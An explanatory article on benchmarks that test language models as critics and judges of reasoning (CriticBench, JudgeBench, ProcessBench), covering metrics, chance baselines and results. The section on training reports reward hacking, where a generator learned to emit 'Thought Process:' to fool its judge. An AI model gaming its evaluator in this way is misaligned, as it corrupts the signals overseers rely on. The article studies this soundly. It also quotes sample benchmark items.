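# Benchmarks for judging and critiquing language-model reasoning: CriticBench, JudgeBench, ProcessBench and their successors

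## What critics, judges and verifiers do, and why they are tested

A critic is a language model asked to determine whether, where or why a piece of reasoning is wrong. The reasoning usually comes from another language model, the generator, and may be a worked solution to a mathematics problem, a computer program or an argument for one answer to a multiple-choice question. Sometimes one model does both jobs under different prompts. A judge is a critic that compares two or more responses and picks the best, while a verifier is a critic that decides whether a solution, or a single step of it, is correct. Papers use these terms loosely, often applying different ones to the same model doing the same job.

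Reward models are similar to critics, but developers train them to give a response a numerical score rather than a written verdict. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution separately. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) treats judges and reward models as distinct but converging, since each can be used for the other's task.

Developers use critics to grade models when no answer key exists or when answers are too long to match against one. They also use critics to choose among many generated answers to the same question, to provide a training signal for models, and to help people oversee work that is too long or too hard to check unaided. In all these uses, there is usually no known answer to check the critic against, so its mistakes are hard to notice. Benchmarks for critics avoid this problem by using solutions whose flaws are already known from an answer key or from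 human experts.

### One solution, four tests

A specimen from *ProcessBench* by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) shows what such a benchmark contains. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote the solution. A step is a stretch of text that makes one move in the argument, usually a paragraph, and the count starts at 0:

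- Step 0 recalls that the cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1 subtracts 360 from 568 and arrives at cos 208°.
- Step 2 states that cos x = cos(180° − x), and so turns cos 208° into cos(−28°).
- Step 3 uses the rule cos(−x) = cos x to get cos 28°, which leads to the answer 28.

Step 2 is missing a minus sign. The correct identity is cos(180° − x) = −cos x, and cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos 28° is about +0.88. The solution should have used cos x = cos(360° − x), which gives 360 − 208 = 152, the right answer.

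In the simplest test, a model judges whether a whole solution is correct. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) prompts a model to review an answer, look for problems in it and finish with "correct" or "wrong". For the cosine solution, the reply should be "wrong". A critic could reach that verdict without following the argument, by solving the problem itself and noticing that 152 is not 28. It could also guess at random and be right half the time.

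In the pairwise format, which Tan and colleagues use, the judge is given this solution beside one that gets from 208 to 152 with valid steps, and has to pick the valid one. They show every pair twice with the order swapped, because many judges favour the solution in a particular position, and a judge that changes its choice after the swap gets no credit. A judge can still succeed by solving the problem independently, and one of the judge prompts they test includes an instruction to write a reference answer first.

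It works less well on the first-error task, the format of ProcessBench. The critic must name the earliest wrong step, or return −1 if there is none. Here the correct reply is 2. Comparing the solution's answer with the correct one, 152, shows that the solution contains an error, but the critic still has to find the step. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from late 2024, tested the identity on 30°, found that cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs, and correctly answered 2.

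The most detailed format requires a label on every step. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) prompt a critic for a yes or no on each one. Steps 0 and 1 are correct and step 2 is not. Step 3 is correct on its own, since cos(−28°) equals cos 28°, but Pandit and colleagues mark any step that derives from an earlier mistake as wrong. A critic that calls step 3 correct is therefore following a different marking rule rather than misreading the mathematics. Zheng and colleagues think the status of such steps is debatable, so their task stops at the first error.

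### Right answers and sound reasoning

In the cosine example, the bad step produces a bad answer, so an answer key would have been enough to reject the solution. But an answer key can also accept a faulty solution. In a multiple-choice question given by Lin and colleagues, one machine makes a yo-yo every 6 minutes and another makes one every 9, and the task is to find how long they take to make ten between them. The correct answer is 36 minutes, option C. The model's solution calculates 60 minutes for the first machine alone and 90 for the second, jumps to 120 without explanation, and ends with "C) 120". An automatic check of the letter passes it, but GPT-4 and a human reviewer both marked it wrong.

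An outcome label depends only on whether the final answer is right. A process error is a wrong or unjustified step, whether or not the final answer is right. The yo-yo solution has a favourable outcome label and at least one process error. Outcome labels are popular because a short program can produce thousands of them, while experts need many hours to label the steps of solutions to hard mathematics problems. But as Pandit and colleagues put it, a right answer is necessary but not sufficient for a correct solution. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, add that grading only answers can make a model look more capable than it is. They consider this kind of grading especially unsuitable for mathematics, because mathematicians reject a result with a faulty derivation even when the number is right.

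The distinction also applies to process reward models (PRMs), despite their name. Labelling steps by hand is slow, so many developers automate it. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes the usual method, in which a model continues the solution from a given step several times and the step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. A model that continued from the false identity in step 2 might notice the error and still arrive at 152, and the step would then be labelled correct. A PRM trained on such labels learns whether a step can still lead to the right answer rather than whether the step is true.

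### Two accuracies instead of one

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 solutions, 90 correct and 10 flawed, and the critic has to identify the flawed ones. The numbers below are invented.

| Critic | Correct solutions approved (of 90) | Flawed solutions caught (of 10) | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on flawed items | Accuracy on correct items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 100% |
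| Checks, with some mistakes | 72 | 8 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 10 | 10% | 100% | 0% |

The first critic has the higher overall accuracy, though it has done no checking. Its 90% is just the share of correct solutions in the set. On a set with 50 correct and 50 flawed solutions, it would score 50%, while the second critic would still score 80%. The figures in the last two columns don't change with the mix, and together they show how each critic behaves, though either one alone tells us little. Accuracy on flawed items is how often the critic is right about solutions or steps that contain an error, and accuracy on correct items is how often it is right about those that don't.

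The 2024 ProcessBench results include a real case of this. On Omni-MATH, the benchmark's hardest subset, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct approved nearly everything, scoring 98.3% on correct solutions and 0.9% on flawed ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found fault with nearly every correct solution, scoring 0.8% on those, and correctly located the error in 32.0% of the flawed ones. The subset has 759 flawed and 241 correct solutions, so the first model gave about 244 right replies and the second about 245. A single accuracy figure would be about 24% for both and would not show that they fail in opposite ways.

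Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, report a less extreme case from safety work at Meta, where a judge had to spot policy violations that made up 8.3% of a test set. One judge caught 76% of the violations and the other 57%. The second still had higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the harmless items. Collot and colleagues recommend averaging the accuracy on violations and the accuracy on harmless items, which ranks the first judge higher. ProcessBench uses the harmonic mean (balanced F1) instead, and Hard2Verify reports both. The harmonic mean penalises a gap between the two accuracies more heavily, so a critic that approves everything averages 50% but has a harmonic mean of zero. Pairwise tests avoid the problem because each pair has exactly one right choice, so a judge cannot approve everything.

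### What an unreliable critic costs

When a critic grades models, its errors distort the grades in a predictable way. The extreme case is a critic that approves everything and so awards every model 100%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a more ordinary one, with 90% accuracy on correct responses and 70% on incorrect ones. If θ is the share of a model's answers that are truly right, the critic will on average report

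0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ),

because it also passes 30% of the wrong answers. A model that is right 40% of the time scores 54%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 66%. Weak models gain, models above 75% lose, and a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. Collot and colleagues derive the general rule: the critic multiplies every difference between models by the sum of its two accuracies minus one, in this case 0.6. Lee and colleagues show how to undo the distortion, given a sample of responses that people have also graded. In one of their settings it takes about 200 such responses to bring the uncertainty under 10 points. The shrinkage rule assumes, though, that the critic errs equally often on both models. If one model's style fools it more, the ranking itself can come out wrong.

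A critic's errors matter more when it chooses among sampled answers, because they limit the system's accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives this limit for a system that draws many answers to a problem and submits one at random from those the critic accepts. If the generator is right 30% of the time, and the same critic accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, then 27% of all samples are right and accepted, and 21% are wrong and accepted. The submitted answer is therefore right at most 27/48, or 56%, of the time, however many answers the system draws, although ten samples would contain a right answer 97% of the time.

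The same gap between having a right answer and finding it appears in real data. Iyengar reports that with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, at least one sample is right on 98% of problems, while the accuracy of a majority vote among the samples stays near 43%. Using several critics does not necessarily help. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges, so additional judges often repeat the mistake. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), an earlier study of code generation, found that more attempts can do harm when wrong submissions are penalized. The model solves the easy tasks within a few tries, and an accepted answer to one of the remaining hard tasks is more likely to be wrong.

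In training, the generator adapts to the critic, so the two accuracies are no longer enough to evaluate the critic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker decides what to reward. Random errors mostly slow learning, by the same factor by which they shrink differences in grading. In one experiment the survey cites, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from about 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with clean rewards. False approvals that the generator can learn to provoke are far worse. One judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and after training against it, 94% of the generator's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) documents the general pattern in a language model,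 with the verifier's reward rising as correctness falls. Gupta and Joshi also point out that what counts as a false approval depends on the trainer's aim. If the reward should reflect valid reasoning, passing the yo-yo solution is an error, and a generator could learn from it.

The remaining use is to help people judge a model's work. Researchers call this scalable oversight, which *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes as the problem of how a weak human or model can reliably supervise a stronger system. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw model-written critiques. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its trainers preferred critiques from CriticGPT, a model for finding bugs in code, to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases on naturally occurring bugs, partly because CriticGPT invented fewer problems.

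By October 2025 the company's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside users. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately let it miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They also worry that a team might treat a clean review as a guarantee. For checking code during training, they want a critic that catches as much as possible, even if it is over-sensitive. That fits the finding that false approvals do the most damage in training. These different needs are also a reason to look at accuracy on flawed items and on correct ones separately, even when a benchmark combines them. A critic that scores 90% on flawed items and 70% on correct ones has the same average as a critic with the figures reversed, but the first is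 better suited to training and the second to reviewing a colleague's code.

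## Right-or-wrong verdicts on whole solutions: CriticBench

Three research groups have used the name CriticBench for three different benchmarks. Two of these require only a right-or-wrong verdict on a whole solution, so readers can easily compare their scores by mistake, even though the scores are unrelated.

Luo, Lin and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the first CriticBench in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023). They had Google's PaLM-2 models answer questions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), HumanEval (164 Python programming exercises) and TruthfulQA (questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions). From 780,000 sampled answers they kept 3,234, half of them right and half wrong. To make the wrong answers convincing, they chose maths and TruthfulQA answers that ended in the most common wrong result, and programs that passed most of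 the unit tests but failed at least one. For maths and TruthfulQA, they also kept only questions where PaLM-2 gave the right answer roughly as often as the most common wrong one.

A critic in this test analyses the answer, then gives a verdict, and only the verdict is scored. Since half the answers are wrong, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Medium-sized and smaller models scored close to that. The largest PaLM-2 did clearly better on maths and TruthfulQA, but reached only 54.14% on code. These scores are low partly because the selection of answers favoured mistakes that PaLM-2 models often make.

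The name CriticBench usually refers to the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, which contains the yo-yo problem. This may be partly because its data are available. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares critique benchmarks and lists the data of Lin and colleagues as released and those of Luo and colleagues as unreleased.

CriticEval was originally the third benchmark called CriticBench. Lan and colleagues posted the first version on 21 February 2024, and a later paper by the same group still cites it as "Criticbench: Evaluating large language models as critic". The version in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, is titled *CriticEval*. It covers nine tasks, including summarising, translation, chat, maths and code, and tests four skills: criticising a response, comparing two responses, correcting a response and rating another model's critique. Unlike the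 other two benchmarks, it also grades the text of the critique.

### How Lin and colleagues built their benchmark

Lin and colleagues took questions from 15 existing datasets in five domains. The last column of the table below shows the share of responses in each domain that they labelled as incorrect.

| Domain | Source datasets (number of responses) | Total | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K (250), MATH (500), AQuA (254), TabMWP (300) | 1,304 | 66.5% |
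| Commonsense | CSQA (300), AmbigNQ (300), StrategyQA (229), HotpotQA (300) | 1,129 | 44.0% |
| Symbolic | Penguins (146), Colored Object (250), Date (250) | 646 | 34.5% |
| Code | MBPP (300), HumanEval (164) | 464 | 62.9% |
| Algorithmic | Object Counting (250), Repeat Copy (32) | 282 | 34.0% |

"Commonsense" is a loose label, since HotpotQA and AmbigNQ mostly test factual knowledge. The symbolic questions are small puzzles about tables, coloured objects and calendar dates. The algorithmic questions require following simple instructions carefully. In one, the model must repeat the phrase "all cars eat gas" four times, leaving out the words that start with vowels on the odd repetitions.

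Eight models generated the responses: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and three sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model derived from LLaMA. Lin and colleagues threw out responses with no valid reasoning, such as one that kept repeating the same expression, and sampled at random from the rest. The errors are therefore natural, made by the models themselves rather than planted in correct solutions by researchers. Random sampling leaves in many obvious mistakes that Luo and colleagues would have filtered out.

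Labelling began with an automatic check against the answer key or, for code, the unit tests. GPT-4 then judged every response, and people reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the automatic check. The review changed labels in both directions. One HumanEval exercise asked for a program that returns the words in a sentence that have a prime number of letters. The generator's program compared each word's length with a list of primes that stopped at 7, so it would drop an 11-letter word such as "mathematics". It passed every unit test because none of them contained a word that long, but GPT-4 and the human reviewer both marked it wrong. A HotpotQA response, "Polk County", failed the automatic match because the key had only "polk", and the reviewer changed its label to correct.

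People reviewed only the items where GPT-4 and the automatic check disagreed, so a wrong label stayed whenever both made the same mistake. GPT-4 was also one of the critics being tested, and on those items it would get credit for repeating its mistake. Its lead over the other models may therefore be slightly too large, though the size of the effect can't be determined from the published scores.

### A constant answer scores 68.1

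Lin and colleagues score critics with an error-detection F1. It combines two quantities:

- Precision (P) is the share of the responses a critic called wrong that really are wrong.
- Recall (R) is the share of the wrong responses that the critic called wrong.

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which the benchmark reports on a scale from 0 to 100. Recall is accuracy on flawed items. Accuracy on correct items affects the score only through precision, which each false alarm lowers.

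Of the 3,825 responses, 51.63% are wrong. A critic that flips a coin has a precision of 51.63%, since its flags land on wrong responses in proportion to their number, and a recall of 50%. That gives an F1 of 50.8, the baseline that Lin and colleagues print in their results table. But a critic that calls every response wrong has the same precision and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is

2 × 0.5163 × 1 / (0.5163 + 1) = 0.681, or 68.1.

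A critic that flags a random share q of the responses gets an F1 score of 2 × 0.5163q / (0.5163 + q), which rises with q. The coin flip is a lenient baseline because a critic can beat it by 17 points by flagging every response without reading any of them.

The table below gives some of the 2024 results under three prompts. The first asks for only a verdict, the second for an analysis followed by a verdict, and the third includes worked examples of good critiques (a "few-shot" prompt). Auto-J and UltraCM are models trained to write critiques.

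| Critic | Verdict only | Analysis, then verdict | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.9 | 51.4 | 59.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70b chat | 67.6 | 53.2 | 59.9 |
| Mixtral-8×7b | – | – | 64.0 |
| Vicuna-33b | 24.0 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Vicuna-13b | 41.0 | 11.8 | 46.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7b chat | 60.5 | 46.8 | 42.3 |
| Auto-J-13b | – | 65.3 | – |
| UltraCM-13b | – | 61.1 | – |
| *Always "wrong"* | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
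| *Coin flip* | 50.8 | 50.8 | 50.8 |

With worked examples in the prompt, eight of the 15 models beat random guessing, and models that were better at answering the questions themselves generally scored higher. Lin and colleagues conclude that models with more than 13 billion parameters have some ability to critique. But only GPT-4 also beat the constant answer with this prompt, and the runner-up, Mixtral-8×7b, fell four points short of it. Across the other two prompts, the only other score to beat it was GPT-3.5's 69.9.

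A model can score below 68.1 and still have some skill at spotting flawed responses. A hypothetical critic that catches 60% of the flawed responses and approves 80% of the correct ones would have an F1 of 67.1 on this benchmark, a point below the critic that flags every response without reading it. LLaMA-2-7b chat scored 60.5 with the verdict-only prompt, but a program that flagged 73% of responses at random would score the same. A middling F1 therefore doesn't show whether a model has any skill, and the results table omits the separate accuracies on flawed and correct responses that would show it. Balanced F1 doesn't have this weakness.

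### What prompts and training change

Lin and colleagues do give flag rates for one model, and these show how much a score can depend on how readily a critic objects. Vicuna-13b called 22.04% of the responses wrong under the verdict-only prompt and 4.8% when it had to write an analysis first. Its F1 fell from 41.0 to 11.8. From the flag rates and the F1 scores one can work back to the two accuracies:

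| Vicuna-13b | Accuracy on flawed items | Accuracy on correct items | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | about 29% | about 86% | about 69% |
| Analysis, then verdict | about 6% | about 97% | about 70% |

The model objected far less often under the second prompt, but its objections were right equally often under both. Lin and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to too little training on critique tasks, which leaves the model struggling without clear examples.

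They also call few-shot prompting "always the better choice", but their table doesn't support this for critique. Of the ten models they tested both ways, five scored between 8 and 18 points higher with the verdict-only prompt, including GPT-3.5 and all three LLaMA-2 chat models. The prompts' wording might explain part of this. The verdict-only prompt includes the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are problems and presents another model's work as the critic's own. The few-shot prompt leaves open whether the answer is correct. A prompt that makes a model more likely to judge answers wrong will tend to raise its F1 even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

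The same doubt applies to critique training. Auto-J and UltraCM, both with 13 billion parameters, were trained on critiques written by GPT-4. With the analysis prompt, they scored 65.3 and 61.1, compared with 51.4 for GPT-3.5 and 42.9 for LLaMA-2-13b chat. Lin and colleagues take this as proof that critique training works. The improvement over LLaMA-2-13b chat is large, but both models still score lower than a constant answer would, and lower than GPT-3.5 when it gives only a verdict.

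Stronger evidence came later in 2024 from *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In that study, four models criticised the same responses, then GPT-4 discarded the faulty remarks and merged the rest into one critique. Training on these merged critiques, followed by reinforcement learning, raised InternLM2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 24.7 to 75.7 on CriticBench. Most of that rise means little, because always answering "wrong" would score 68.1. But the trained model did beat that baseline, while the other critique-trained models in the comparison did not, including Auto-J at 67.4 and UltraCM at 59.4 in this rerun. The improvement is clearest in mathematics, where the baseline is hardest to beat. The trained model scored 89.4 there, almost ten points above it.

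However, general progress in language models brought much of the same improvement. Llama-3-8B, a general chat model of about the same size with no special critique training, scored 70.7 in the same comparison, and its 70-billion-parameter version scored 76.8.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A critique can reach the correct verdict through faulty reasoning. Suppose a critic of the cosine solution overlooks the false identity, wrongly claims that 568 − 360 isn't 208, and concludes that the solution is wrong. CriticBench gives this critique full credit because it scores only the verdict.

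Lin and colleagues recognize that scoring a critique only on its right-or-wrong verdict loses detail, but they defend the choice on two grounds. First, more detailed scoring requires criteria that differ from task to task, and someone to apply them. Human graders are expensive, and GPT-4 has errors and biases of its own. If GPT-4 did the grading, the benchmark could also no longer test GPT-4. Second, they argue that for reasoning tasks, the most important thing for a critique to establish is whether the reasoning or its result contains an error. They still list better measures as future work.

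Luo and colleagues make a bolder assumption for their own benchmark, that a verdict's accuracy can stand in for the quality of the analysis behind it. They base this on earlier findings that models which reach the right answer also tend to reason soundly. But those findings concern solving problems, where faulty reasoning seldom produces the right number. A verdict has only two possible values, so a bad analysis will often reach the right one by luck.

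CriticEval takes the more ambitious approach of grading the critiques themselves, but it relies on GPT-4 to do so. Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 draft critiques, which human experts corrected, and then used GPT-4 to grade other critiques from 1 to 10 with the corrected ones as a reference. GPT-4's grades were much less reliable without the references, which brought them close to human judgements. GPT-4-turbo scored highest at criticising single responses, with 7.84 against 6.03 for the next model. It may have deserved that lead, but a model from the same family drafted the reference critiques and did the grading, a circularity that Lin and colleagues wanted to avoid.

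CriticBench's F1 score does not measure the quality of a critic's reasons, and how much this matters depends on how the critic is used. A system that discards wrong answers from a set of samples uses only the verdicts, so bad reasons do no harm if the verdicts are good. For someone trying to repair a solution, a false reason can be worse than no critique. CriticBench has a separate correction task, in which the model rewrites the answer after its critique, but the F1 score does not include it.

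### Scores in 2026

Researchers still use CriticBench, though mostly as one test among several. Ren, Lou and colleagues (*Learning from Failures*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to correct its own failed solutions to maths problems, then used CriticBench to see whether it had also become a better critic. They tested it on four of the five domains, omitting code. The table compares their scores with the 2024 few-shot results and the score of the constant answer in each domain. This comparison assumes that their scores follow the benchmark's F1 formula.

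| Domain | Always "wrong" | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-4 (2024) | Qwen3-4B before training (2026) | Qwen3-32B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 79.9 | 62.0 | 92.6 | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| Commonsense | 61.1 | 50.2 | 71.6 | 58.2 | 67.4 |
| Symbolic | 51.3 | 64.5 | 90.8 | 83.7 | 94.4 |
| Code | 77.2 | 73.1 | 91.4 | – | – |
| Algorithmic | 50.8 | 46.2 | 63.5 | 50.7 | 56.1 |

In mathematics, a model with 4 billion parameters now matches the GPT-4 of 2024, and one eight times its size is barely better. That part of the benchmark is close to saturated, meaning the best scores are too high and too close together to tell good critics apart. Training raised Qwen3-4B's mathematics score only from 92.8 to 94.0. Its scores in the other three domains rose by 3 to 7 points, although the training contained only mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, without the correction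 exercises, produced nearly all of these gains.

On commonsense and algorithmic tasks, Qwen3-32B scores below the GPT-4 of 2024, and on algorithmic tasks the untrained Qwen3-4B does no better than giving the same verdict every time. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that models were weak critics on algorithmic and symbolic tasks. They argued that these tasks require attention to detail, and that models handle errors of logic, as in code, better than errors of detail, such as a miscounted list or a skipped word.

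Part of that pattern comes from the scoring, because F1 falls when there are fewer errors to find. A critic with 80% accuracy on both flawed and correct responses would score 84 in mathematics, where two thirds of the responses are wrong, and 73 on the algorithmic tasks, where one third are. That explains an 11-point gap, but GPT-4's scores in the two domains differ by 29, so the weakness on algorithmic tasks looks real, although only 96 of the algorithmic responses are wrong, which is a small sample. Symbolic tasks also demand attention to detail, but Qwen3-32B scores slightly higher on them than in mathematics, so the explanation no longer fits them, at least for the larger model.

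Ren and colleagues report an average of 78.0 for Qwen3-32B, which isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's overall 86.0 from 2024. The 78.0 is a plain average of four domains, in which the 282 algorithmic responses count as much as the 1,304 mathematical ones, whereas the 86.0 pools all the responses, including code. Averaged the same way over the same four domains, GPT-4 scores 79.6 and the constant answer 60.8. The comparison is still rough because the prompts may differ. It is also weak evidence about the best critics of 2026, since Ren and colleagues tested only open Qwen models on CriticBench, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

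Some newer work on training critics uses other tests and scores. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its critic on JudgeBench and three sets of programming problems. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses balanced F1, on the grounds that correct items often outnumber flawed ones. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on flawed ones alongside the balanced score. On MR-GSM8K, a set of graded solutions to grade-school problems, one process reward model correctly judged 99.0% of the correct solutions but only 29.0% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 44.8.

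## Choosing the correct answer of two: JudgeBench

Each JudgeBench item contains a pair of responses, exactly one of which is correct, so a judge can't raise its score just by objecting more often, as a critic can on CriticBench. Tan and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### The objection to crowd preferences

Earlier tests of judges, such as MT-Bench and FairEval, measured how often a judge agreed with people about which response was better. Tan and colleagues accept this measure for easy questions. On a hard proof or program, though, crowd workers with limited time often can't tell which response is right, and may choose the one that is longer or sounds more plausible. A judge with the same preferences would then score well.

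JudgeBench proposes a fixed order of priorities for judging responses. A response should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and style should matter only between responses that are equal on both counts. In the paper's example, a model is asked to name Spain's capital. The answer "Barcelona" is wrong, but it is better than "1+1=2", which is true, because it at least attempts to answer the question. The benchmark tests the second priority, correctness, and takes its labels from answer keys and program tests rather than from people's preferences.

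### How the pairs are made

The questions come from three existing datasets with answers that a program can check.

| Category | Source | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro: college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench: logic puzzles and similar problems | 98 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench: mostly competition problems | 56 |
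| Coding | LiveCodeBench: programming-contest problems | 42 |

GPT-4o answered each question several times, and an automatic checker marked the answers. Tan and colleagues kept only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 100 per subject, only 347 had both correct and incorrect responses, and they randomly selected 11 pairs per subject from these.

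The automatic checkers were sometimes too strict. MMLU-Pro's checker looks for a pattern in the text, so it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. A pair that used that response as its wrong answer would contain two correct answers. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini check every response too, ignoring format. They dropped responses on which the two checkers disagreed, so a wrong label remains only if both made the same mistake.

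Using several generators would have been simpler, but it would have given judges easier ways to choose. A weak model's mistakes may be obvious beside a strong model's answer. Models also differ in style, and judges tend to favour their own writing. With one generator, both responses in a pair have much the same style, and average lengths are nearly equal, at 562 tokens (word fragments) for right responses and 561 for wrong ones. However, the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself, because they consist of questions it answers correctly only some of the time.

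With only 350 pairs, small differences between judges' scores mean little. To check the rankings, Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770 and retested six models. The six ranked in the same order as before, though GPT-4o's score fell from 50.6% to 46.5%.

### What a guessing judge scores

A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit for picking the right response both times, or for picking it once and declaring a tie the other time. Everything else is wrong, including two ties and a change of mind. A judge's chance level therefore depends on how it guesses:

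| Judge with no ability to tell right from wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Flips a coin for every verdict | 25% |
| Picks "first", "second" or "tie" at random | 33% |
| Always picks the first response | 0% |
| Always declares a tie | 0% |
| Gives each response a fixed score that has nothing to do with correctness | 50% |

A judge that flips a coin has to be right in both orders, which happens ½ × ½ = ¼ of the time. With ties allowed, three of the nine equally likely combinations count as correct. A judge that always picks the first response changes its choice when the order is swapped, so it is inconsistent on every pair. The last row applies to reward models, which score each response without seeing the other. Swapping the order doesn't change their scores, so a random guess has to be right only once per pair.

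If a judge without a tie option has no skill and changes its choice on a share *i* of pairs, it gets half of the remaining pairs right, so its expected score is

(1 − *i*) / 2.

Real judges come close to these extremes. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023, picked the first response in 624 of 700 trials with a plain prompt and scored 7.4%. With a longer prompt that allowed ties, it declared a tie 618 times and scored 6.6%. At the other end, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a judge based on embeddings, which are numerical representations of texts. It scored 47.5%, with an uncertainty range of 42.6% to 51.8%. That shows no detectable skill for a judge of this kind, although it would be a good score for a coin-flipper.

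### Was GPT-4o guessing?

With a plain prompt that asked only for a choice, GPT-4o picked the right response in both orders on 178 of the 350 pairs, or 50.9%. Flipping a coin for each order would do so on about 88 pairs. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's score as "no better than random guessing", but that would be true only if its choice never changed when the order changed. If its choice changed on a fifth of the pairs, its chance level was 40%, and it was right on 64% of the pairs where its choice stayed the same. The paper reports how often the fine-tuned judges' choices changed, but not how often GPT-4o's did, so GPT-4o's exact margin over chance is unknown.

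The better prompt, from a chatbot leaderboard called Arena-Hard, has the judge answer the question itself before comparing the responses. It raised GPT-4o's score to 56.6%, about two and a half standard errors above even the 50% baseline, so GPT-4o judged these pairs poorly, but better than chance.

The 50% baseline is also unfair to the fine-tuned judges, models trained specifically for judging. Tan and colleagues report that all of them except Skywork's two score well below random guessing. The table applies the formula above to five of the fine-tuned judges.

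| Fine-tuned judge | Score | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts | Chance level at that inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork critic, 70B | 57.4% | 18.3% | 40.9% |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 53.4% | 18.9% | 40.6% |
| Auto-J, 13B | 36.6% | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 34.9% | 52.3% | 23.9% |
| JudgeLM, 7B | 25.1% | 59.7% | 20.1% |

The last column is approximate for the bottom three, which sometimes gave ties or unusable verdicts. Still, all five score above their own chance level, though JudgeLM only slightly. They are unreliable mainly because their verdicts are inconsistent, not because they can't distinguish right from wrong responses at all. PandaLM, however, seems to be guessing. It declared a tie in 479 of 700 trials, gave no usable verdict in another 62, and scored 13.1%. A judge that gave ties and unusable verdicts as often as PandaLM and guessed the rest of the time would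 score about 17%.

### Results from 2024 and early 2025

The general-purpose and reasoning models in this table all used the Arena-Hard prompt, except in the first row. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44 | 48 | 66 | 62 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 54 | 75 | 60 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 66 | 66 | 64 | 64.3 |
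| Skywork critic, 70B (fine-tuned) | 56 | 55 | 73 | 48 | 57.4 |
| ChatEval (multi-agent) | 32 | 32 | 45 | 31 | 34.0 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 63 | 53 | 64 | 55 | 59.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 60 | 66 | 84 | 50 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 59 | 83 | 80 | 93 | 73.1 |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 66 | 80 | 86 | 86 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning model) | 68 | 90 | 88 | 100 | 80.9 |

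In ChatEval, two copies of GPT-4o discuss the responses, one playing a member of the public and the other a critic. Each then gives both responses a score from 1 to 10, and the response with the higher average wins. ChatEval scored 17 points lower than a single GPT-4o with the plain prompt. Ties between the averages may explain some of the gap.

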